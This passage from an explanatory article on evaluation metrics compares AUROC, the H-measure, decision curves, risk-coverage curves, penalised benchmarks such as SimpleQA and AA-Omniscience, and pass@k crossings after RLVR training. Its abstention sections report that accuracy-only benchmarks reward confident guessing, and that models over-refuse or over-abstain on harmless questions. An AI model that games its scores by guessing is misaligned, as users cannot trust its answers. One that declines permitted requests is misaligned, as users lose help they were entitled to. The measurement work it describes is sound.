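2. For each value of c, a classifier has a threshold that minimises its expected cost. If its scores are accurate probabilities, the rule is to flag every item whose probability of harm is above c.
3. An evaluator who doesn't know c can average these minimum costs over all values of c, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
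4. If the weights follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, this average equals 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − AUROC).

Ranking by AUROC is therefore the same as ranking by average cost with weights taken from each classifier's own scores. If many items have scores near 0.1, then c = 0.1 gets a large weight. A classifier that scores the same items differently has different weights. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, cases where a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm get about 26% of the weight for detector A and about 20% for detector B. Hand called this incoherent, because how bad a miss is depends on the problem, not on the classifier. He likened it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

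Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default is the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric, peaks where both errors cost the same, and falls to zero at the extremes. H is the fraction by which the classifier reduces the expected cost, compared with one that cannot tell the two classes apart. In an example with bank customers, one model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were barely better than guessing and the data set was small, so the example shows little more than that the order can flip.

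The default weights, Beta(2,2), suit safety filters badly because only about 0.03% of the weight falls on cases where a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed asymmetric weights for problems where one class is rare, while accepting that no choice can be fully objective. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) recommends a version whose weights, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, peak where a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. But the distribution is so broad that about 80% of the weight still falls on cases where a miss is less than nine times as bad. Hand and Anagnostopoulos regard weights chosen for the particular problem as the ideal, and a safety team should choose its weights that way.

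### The replies to Hand

Flach and colleagues replied that Hand's conclusion depends on users always choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost. If someone instead picks a test item at random and uses its score as the threshold, and every value of x on the cost-curve axis is equally likely, the expected cost on the scale of that plot is (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4. The weights then no longer depend on the classifier, so AUROC is coherent after all. But no safety team would set a filter this way. Even a perfect detector has an expected cost of 1/4 under this rule, because a random threshold usually misclassifies some items that the detector could have separated.

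Their criticism of H is harder to answer. They showed that H is a rescaled area under the cost curve, except that it uses different weights and treats the base rate differently. H's Beta(2,2) weighting is no less arbitrary than weighting all values equally.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compares two models, a naive Bayes classifier with an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUROC of 0.67, under three rules for setting the threshold. The figures below are expected costs, averaged over all cost ratios with equal weight, so lower is better.

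| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the score that would be best if scores were accurate probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of items flagged equals the miss's share of the two costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model orders the items better, but its scores are poor estimates of probability. It does better only under the last rule, which uses only the order of the scores. So two teams with the same costs and the same two models could rightly choose different models because they set thresholds differently.

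Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept part of this in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?* They agree that AUROC is coherent when outside limits, such as a fixed number of human reviewers, determine the share of items a team can examine. But AUROC then treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate. For safety filters, this unrealistic weighting matters more than the dispute about coherence.

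### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a prediction model would help doctors decide whom to treat. The user first sets a threshold probability, the lowest estimated risk at which they would act, based on their own view of how bad each kind of error is. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold from the gain P from treating someone who has the disease and the loss L from treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk p satisfies p × P > (1 − p) × L, so the threshold probability is L/(L + P). If catching a harmful request is worth 100 false alarms, the threshold probability is 1/101, or about 1%.

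*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* argues that nobody could act on a model's output without a threshold probability, in reply to the objection that the threshold is unknown. A predicted risk of 40% does not help a doctor who cannot tell whether 40% is high or low.

Given a threshold probability t, the model's net benefit is

net benefit = base rate × TPR − (1 − base rate) × FPR × t/(1 − t).

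Net benefit is the number of harmful items caught minus a penalty for false alarms. In a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, detector A at its best threshold catches 482 and raises about 15,900 false alarms. If 100 false alarms cancel out one catch, A's net benefit is equivalent to about 320 catches with no false alarms. Detector B catches 642 and raises about 6,700 false alarms, so its net benefit is about 575.

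A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside lines for acting on everyone and on no one. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that a decision curve and the corresponding kind of cost curve always rank models the same way at a given threshold. The choice between the two plots therefore depends mostly on which units are easier to read.

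Unlike an ordinary cost curve, a decision curve applies the threshold probability directly to the model's scores, so it penalises scores that are poor probabilities, which can be an advantage. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for finding prostate cancer. The one with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) had less accurate probabilities. A doctor cannot tell from either fact which model to use, but net benefit takes both into account.

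Decision curves can mislead when used on AI safety filters. If a filter was trained on data that was half harmful, its scores will usually be far too high for traffic in which 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Its decision curve will look very poor at a threshold of 1%, even if a different cutoff would work well. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a second curve that shows the net benefit with the best cutoff at each cost ratio. The gap between the curves is the net benefit the operator could gain by correcting the scores without changing the model.

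Decision curves also don't average well. Net benefit fixes the value of a catch at 1 and lets the cost of a false alarm vary with the threshold, and Millard and colleagues warn that this is often wrong when different thresholds represent different treatments or patients. Flores and colleagues offer an alternative for users who can name a range of plausible cost ratios but not a single one. They average the expected cost over that range only, using a modified Brier score. (The ordinary Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and amounts to averaging over all cost ratios equally.)

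Guidelines disagree about whether to offer a drug that prevents breast cancer at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. In a comparison of four models that predict this risk, one that had been adjusted to focus on the 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others (lower is better). When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model did best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. It kept its lead under moderate changes to the range but fell to last place when the range widened to cover every possible threshold.

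## Systems that can decline to answer: risk and coverage

A question-answering model that can decline to answer can make two kinds of mistake. It can give a wrong answer, which corresponds to a filter's miss, or decline a question it would have answered correctly, which corresponds to a false alarm. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between these mistakes for one model.

### How to build the curve

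To build the curve, a tester has the model answer every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and moves the threshold down the list one answer at a time, recording the coverage and selective risk at each step.

At 100% coverage, selective risk is the model's overall error rate. At lower coverage, it also depends on how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

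The next table fills in the curves for Assistants C and D, the two invented systems that face the same 1,000 questions.

| Answers given | C: wrong answers | C: selective risk | D: wrong answers | D: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 5% | 3 | 1% |
| 600 | 45 | 7.5% | 30 | 5% |
| 800 | 72 | 9% | 72 | 9% |
| 900 | 90 | 10% | 108 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 160 | 16% |

C has the better overall accuracy, 88% against D's 84%. But 88 of D's 160 errors are among its 200 least confident answers, compared with 48 of C's 120. If each assistant declines its own 200 least confident answers, the two are equally accurate on the questions they still answer. If they decline more, D is more accurate.

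A buyer who fixes the coverage at 90% and compares the risks will choose C. A buyer who fixes the risk at 5% and compares the coverages will choose D, which can answer 600 questions within that limit, while C can answer only 300. Both choices are right, because the curves cross at a coverage of 80% and a risk of 9%, and the two buyers are on opposite sides of that point. As long as risk rises steadily with coverage, the two methods can favor different systems only when they compare them on opposite sides of a crossing.

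### Measured curves

Luo and colleagues measured risk and coverage for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before and after several kinds of extra training. One of these, RLCR, rewards the model for right answers and for stating confidence that matches how often it is right. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the original model had a selective risk of 40.9% at 10% coverage, compared with 46.5% for the RLCR version. At 50% coverage, the RLCR version had the lower risk, at 44.7% compared with 45.1%.

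The difference at 50% is too small to mean much, so this is weak evidence of a crossing. The result at 10% is more interesting because the RLCR version's confidence figures were less useful than the original model's for picking out the safest answers, even though they were closer to its actual accuracy (an average gap of 0.23, against 0.40 for the original).

Another kind of training, RLVR, rewards only right answers. The RLVR version's average confidence was 1.00 on questions that all the trained versions got right and 0.98 on questions that they all got wrong, so a threshold can barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. RLSR, the method Luo and colleagues propose, instead rewards the model for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. At full coverage, the RLSR version typically made about as many errors as the other trained versions, or slightly more. Yet it had the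 lowest risk at coverages of 10%, 25% and 50%, on both familiar and new kinds of question.

Luo and colleagues also ran a test at a fixed risk, using questions from medical licensing exams. All three trained versions got between 57% and 59% right when they answered every question. They then allowed at most 25% wrong answers and set each version's threshold on 1,272 questions. The RLVR version couldn't meet the limit at any coverage. On 1,273 new questions, the RLSR version answered 3.0% and got 21.1% of those wrong, while the RLCR version answered 1.4% and got 27.8% of those wrong, which is over the limit.

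These percentages work out to 8 errors in 38 answers for RLSR and 5 in 18 for RLCR. One error fewer would have put RLCR within the limit, so the test is weak evidence about which of the two is more reliable. It does show that systems with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in practice, since RLVR couldn't meet the required standard even by declining almost every question.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

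Most public comparisons don't give whole curves. They report how often each model was right, was wrong or declined, which gives one point per model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

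The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. A score that also accounts for wrong answers gives 1 point for each right answer, subtracts λ points for each wrong answer, and gives 0 for each declined question. Per 100 questions, o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ. The scores are equal when 2 = 49λ, so λ is about 0.04.

The order therefore reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 4% of the credit for a right one. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the exact threshold could be anywhere from 2% to 6%. It is this low because o4-mini answered 51 more questions in every 100 than gpt-5-thinking-mini did, but got only 2 more right and 49 more wrong.

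| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −14 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, both models score lower than a program that always declines. o4-mini falls below that program once the penalty λ exceeds 0.32, and gpt-5-thinking-mini does once λ exceeds 0.85.

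OpenAI measured o4-mini's selective risk as 76% at 99% coverage, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's as 54% at 48% coverage. These figures don't show that the two models' risk-coverage curves cross. If o4-mini had declined to answer the half of the questions it was least confident about, its risk might have fallen a good deal too. Users can rely on the comparison to choose between the models as they come, without adding a confidence threshold of their own.

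OpenAI argues that results like these arise because developers compete on accuracy, which rewards guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" gets none. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses scores higher. OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and argues that adding a few specialised tests would not be enough.

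### Confidence targets

Any such penalty requires choosing λ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, proposes stating the choice in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

The penalty makes t the break-even point. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

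p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75% gives 3, and a target of 90% gives 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3.) This is the same conversion that decision curves use to turn a threshold probability into the weight of a false alarm.

Inverting the conversion gives t = λ/(1 + λ), so the SimpleQA reversal at λ = 0.04 corresponds to a target of about 4%. Anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a 5% chance of being right should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

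Plain accuracy is the special case t = 0, where declining to answer never improves the score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, though its scale might still rate "I don't know" below a fairly good answer with invented facts.

Stating the target matters because a model that isn't told the penalty must use one level of caution for every user. Kalai and colleagues point out that no such model can be best in general unless it is always right. A model that is told the target can move along its risk-coverage curve, answering more questions when t is low and fewer when t is high. They say one such model may be best at every target.

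The ranking can flip even when both models know the target. Suppose Assistants C and D both know it and always choose the best row in their table. At a target of 50%, C answers all 1,000 questions and scores 760, while D's best score is 684. At 90%, D answers 600 and scores 300, while C's best score is 150. Stating the target lets each model respond to the user's needs, but D still sorts its answers better and C still gets more of them right.

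*Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It uses the term "open rubrics" for grading rules that are disclosed to the model. In a case study of four frontier models, the accuracy ranking changed when the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers. Accuracy scores don't include the penalty, so the change must come from how the models responded to it. Some models probably gave up more right answers than others when they became more cautious. If so, an ordinary accuracy ranking partly measures how willing each model is to guess.

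### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declined questions and partly right answers count as 0. This sets λ at 1, or a confidence target of 50%. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't state how much better, so models aren't given the confidence target.

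At the launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest score, 4.8. The published rates imply that Claude was wrong on about 31% of questions, Grok 4 on 39% and GPT-5 on 49%. Claude therefore overtakes GPT-5 when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds roughly 0.2 of the credit for a right one, and overtakes Grok 4 when it exceeds roughly 0.4.

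The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, 26%, but its selective risk was much higher. It got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so more than half of its definite answers were wrong. The hallucination rate would therefore tell a user little about how often the answers given are wrong.

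Newer models have since taken the lead, and the most accurate model has not always had the best score:

| Stage | Highest accuracy | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| With Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 13 |
| With GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| With GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
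| Version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

(The last row isn't comparable with the others, because version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy.)

Even where one model leads on both measures, a different penalty could change the order. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10. Claude's accuracy was 11 points lower, but it gave fewer wrong answers. It would have moved ahead at a penalty of about 1.4 or 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence target just under 60%.

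The current leader is in a similar position. The figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* imply that Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of questions. At a confidence target of 90%, where each wrong answer loses 9 points, its present answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than declining everything. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. It would beat Fable 5.2 at that target if it got more than about 5% of all questions right. Both models might behave differently if the prompt stated the target, so this calculation applies only to their answers under the present instructions.

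With a penalty of 1, only three of the 36 models scored above 0 at the launch, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5. That would make declining every question less competitive, but it would also correspond to a confidence target of 33%, which seems low for questions about law or medicine.

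### The cost of declining

Chat models also err by refusing harmless requests that they mistake for harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. These refusals are false alarms, and the share of harmless requests a model refuses is its FPR. A ranking that counts only harmful answers favours whichever model refuses most, just as a ranking by hallucination rate favours whichever model declines most.

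*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many correct answers models withheld through unnecessary caution on harmless factual questions. Whenever a model declined a question, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway and checked whether it was right. The models declined because they were unsure, which the paper distinguishes from refusing for safety reasons, but withheld answers can be counted the same way in both cases.

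They compared four ways of running GPT-5 mini. The first was to ask the question and nothing more. The second was to tell the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The third was to rank its answers by stated confidence and keep the top 56%. The last was the researchers' own prompt, I-CALM, which asks for a confidence figure, states the payoffs and adds some principles about honesty. Converted to results per 100 questions, their figures are:

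| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| "I don't know" instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| Confidence threshold | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |

The simple "I don't know" instruction removed most of the wrong answers, but the model then gave only 47% of the right answers it could have given. Zong and colleagues call this severe over-abstention. Whether it is too severe depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. Of the four methods, asking only the question is best when λ is below about 0.2, the confidence threshold is best from there up to about 1.3, and the "I don't know" instruction is best above that. A stricter confidence threshold might do even better at high penalties, since the researchers set this one to match I-CALM's coverage.

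The instruction's effect also varied greatly between models. With it, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and a small Llama model answered 0.2%. At such different coverages, differences in their error rates would mostly reflect how they responded to the instruction.

Telling the model exactly how its answers will be scored doesn't fully solve this. I-CALM's prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 70%. If GPT-5 mini had followed that rule with accurate estimates of its own chances, at least 70% of its answers would have been right, but 64.5% were. A buyer who needs a particular error rate therefore has to measure it on the answers the model gives, even when the prompt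 states the target.

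## Many tries, one success: pass@1 and pass@k

The question-answering comparisons above give each system one attempt per question. For users who can try again and discard the failures, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@k can rank two models differently at different values of k.

Let p be a model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

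pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

where E is the average over problems. At k = 1 this is just the average of p, the model's ordinary accuracy.

In another invented example, Model A solves 60% of the problems on every try and never solves the rest. Model B has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each try.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
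| 10 | 60% | 89% |
| 20 | 60% | 99% |

Model A gains nothing from extra attempts because its result on each problem is always the same. Model B overtakes it at the fifth attempt.

Pass@k depends on the whole distribution of p over the problems, not just its average. A model that always solves the same 20% of problems and never solves the rest has the same pass@1 as Model B, but its pass@10 is 20% instead of 89%. For a given average, pass@k is highest when p is the same for every problem, since a second success on a problem adds nothing.

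When k is large, the hardest problems determine how models rank. At k = 256, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to solve the problem, so raising that chance to 50% barely changes pass@256. But a model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, and lowering the chance per attempt to 0.01% reduces this to 2.5%. Training that moves many problems from 5% to 50%, and a few from 1% to 0.01%, therefore raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256.

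### Estimating pass@k

A tester doesn't know p. Drawing k responses per problem and checking whether any is right gives a noisy answer, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c right ones and compute, for each problem,

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no right answer. If 2 of 10 responses are right and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no right answer, and the estimate is 78%.

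This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Putting the observed success rate of 20% straight into the formula for pass@k would give 67%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The estimator works only for k up to n.

### Base models against their trained versions

The best-known reversal on this measure is between a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the same model after RLVR, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, code and visual puzzles. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics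 problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training with GRPO, a common RLVR method. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
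|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between 150 and 450 training steps, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell on both tests. But at 150 steps, the trained model's pass@256 was only 0.8 points below the base model's on Omni-MATH, or about seven of the 821 problems, and it was still higher on MATH500. Three of the six RLVR methods in the same comparison matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on Omni-MATH. Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones across all benchmarks as k increases, but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

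Lucky guesses don't appear to explain the base model's success over hundreds of attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. At least one response reached the answer by valid reasoning on 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the curves there had the same shape.

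Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model quicker at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. On one competition of 30 problems, the base model solved 23 with repeated attempts and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, the model trained by distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, stayed well above its base at every k in their comparison.

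*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the loss. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups for that problem contain no right answer. All eight answers then get the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model, and the rare right answer can disappear before training ever rewards it.

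Zhou tested a remedy based on this account. The base model first tries each training problem eight times. If it fails every time, the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem and doesn't apply the usual reward. On Omni-MATH, the resulting models averaged 29.0% at k = 1 and 73.0% at k = 256, above the base model at both. Ordinary GRPO averaged 25.1% and 68.3%. (These should not count as a second, independent sighting of the reversal. The base model's scores and those of one of the three GRPO runs are the same as Yue and colleagues' to the decimal.)

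Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, found no reversal. They drew 1,024 responses to each problem in a recent set of programming tasks, where guessing is hard. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model led the model it started from by about 10 points at every k they tested from 1 to 1,024. In a separate comparison with 64 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems in the same set that the starting model never solved.

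The starting model had already been through distillation, so it was not a raw base model. Chen and colleagues also trained for longer than most, in stages, and dropped problems as the model learned to solve them reliably. Any of these differences could explain why the trained model kept its lead, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### A test for crossings

Both sides in this dispute read crossings off plotted curves. Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that this is unreliable, even with error bars at each k. A crossing requires both that the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and that it is behind at some larger one. Also, estimates at neighbouring values of k come from the same responses, so twenty neighbouring points that show the trained model behind are hardly more evidence than one.

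Yang's method works on the difference between the two models, problem by problem:

1. For each problem, estimate pass@k for both models and subtract the base model's figure from the trained model's. The average over problems is the difference curve, D(k).
2. Draw a random number from a bell curve for each problem, multiply the problem's deviation from the average by it, and average again. This imitates the effect of having drawn a different set of problems. Each problem keeps the same random number at every k, which preserves the close link between neighbouring points.
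3. Repeat this 4,000 times, noting the largest deviation anywhere on the curve each time, in standard errors.
4. Take the value that 95% of those largest deviations stay below, and draw a band that many standard errors above and below D(k).

The band then has about a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve. Yang counts a crossing as supported only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k. A second, one-sided test checks only whether the trained model is worse at any k, so a model that was worse at every k would fail it without any crossing.

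Yang applied this to nine publicly released RLVR models, using 1,000 problems and the usual limits on response length. Six of the nine curves crossed visibly. Only one, for a version of Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion, and only narrowly. Its band dropped below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a point. After a correction for testing many models, no crossing remained significant. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as their main evidence.

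Failing to find a supported crossing is weak evidence that there is none. For one of the nine models, ProRL-1.5B, Yang calculated that a real crossing of the size in the data would have met the criterion only 14% of the time. To detect crossings more reliably, testers need more problems rather than more attempts at each. For another of the models, about a million responses would detect the loss 88% of the time if spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time if spread over 1,000.

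### Response length

The result can also depend on how long the models may write. Testers set a limit in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and mark a response as wrong if it reaches the limit without a final answer. Base models tend to ramble, so a tight limit hurts them more. Yang ran DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Base model's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Crossing |
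|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Supported |

More than half of the trained model's lead at the 8,000-token limit disappeared when the base model had enough tokens to finish. A token limit can also bias the comparison against trained models. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL hit the limit more often than their base model did, and both scored below it at every k up to 64. At 8,000 tokens, both were ahead at k = 1, with no supported crossing. A pass@k comparison is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't report the token limit.

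For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and drew 128 responses per problem from each model, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
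| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The token limit is unlikely to explain the two crossings, because the base model overtook the trained models even though the limit hurt it more. The limit still cut off 7.8% of the base model's responses, compared with less than 1% of the trained models'.

AceReason-7B stayed ahead at every k up to 128, in line with what Chen and colleagues found. But its lead on these mathematics problems shrank as k grew, and the band excluded zero only up to k = 33. The steady 10-point lead may therefore be specific to programming. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters differ from the two with 7 billion in training as well as size, so the table doesn't show that larger models avoid a reversal in ranking.

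### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

The deficit at large k comes from a small share of the problems. With 128 responses per problem, DeepScaleR's base model solved 33 problems that DeepScaleR never solved, while DeepScaleR solved 12 that its base model never did. The difference, 21 problems out of 1,060, accounts for the whole 2-point deficit at k = 128. For ProRL, the numbers were 33 and 11. Across all the crossings Yang examined, these "locked" problems made up 2% to 3% of the test.

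Removing the locked problems eliminates every crossing. At the largest k, this follows from arithmetic, because the removed problems are exactly the ones that only the base model solved. The responses are better evidence that something systematic happened. On the locked problems, over 99% of the trained models' responses ended normally with a final answer, and a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of them at the 32,000-token limit. In an earlier run of ProRL at 16,000 tokens, a single wrong answer accounted for 88%. On problems of similar difficulty that had not locked, the share was 32%.

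About half the time, this dominant wrong answer was also the base model's most common mistake, so training had apparently reinforced it. The mistake was hard to correct. Yang gave ProRL the start of a correct solution to nine of the locked problems. It never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and it did so in 17% of attempts when given the first 4,096, which was nearly the entire solution.

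Other hard problems went the other way. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 16 of them and ProRL never solved 12, but on the rest the chance of success typically rose about sevenfold. Even problems that were equally hard for the base model could change in opposite directions. The base model solved two problems from the same competition 14 times each in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

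Yang also trained five models from one base model to see whether the training method mattered. Four used versions of GRPO, and the fifth learned from worked solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind by 10 to 17 problems at k = 4,096. Only one of these crossings met the criterion. The model that learned from worked solutions was ahead of the base model at every k, with a lead of 24 problems at k = 4,096.

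### When a crossing has to happen

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, approaches the same reversals through theorems. For each model, let F(p) be the share of problems on which its chance of success is p or lower, and let G(p) be the trained model's F(p) minus the base model's. Then

trained pass@k − base pass@k = −k ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(k−1) G(p) dp.

Where G is positive, the trained model has more problems at or below that level of success. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) shrinks towards zero as k grows, fastest where p is large, so only the hardest problems matter much at large k. Liu and Yang independently prove that the two pass@k curves cross at most as many times as G changes sign. If G is never positive, the trained model is at least as good at every k.

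The bound allows more than one crossing, and Liu constructs cases with up to six. A simpler case with two crossings is a test with equal numbers of hard, medium and easy problems. Training changes the chance of success from 1% to 2% on the hard problems, from 10% to 5% on the medium ones and from 50% to 80% on the easy ones.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
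| 20 | 69% | 66% |
| 100 | 88% | 95% |

The trained model is better for a user with one attempt, worse for a user with 20 and better again for a user with 100. A tester who measured only at one and 100 attempts would miss the reversal. The example also shows a gap in one of Liu's other results, that the curves cross at most once if training keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty. This training keeps the order, but the curves cross at least twice. The result needs a further condition, such as a single level of difficulty separating the problems that improve from those that get worse.

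To find out when a crossing is unavoidable, Liu models a language model as a mixture of solution strategies that it uses on all problems. Training shifts weight towards strategies with high average success. Two conditions together force the base model to win at large k whenever training has raised pass@1:

- Each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems.
- The hardest problems yield only to strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1.

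Suppose a common method solves nine problems in ten and a rare method solves only the tenth. The base model picks the common method 80% of the time, which gives it a pass@1 of 74%. Training raises that share to 99%, and pass@1 rises to 89%. But with ten attempts at each problem, the base model solves 99% of the problems and the trained model solves 91%, because the trained model hardly ever tries the rare method.

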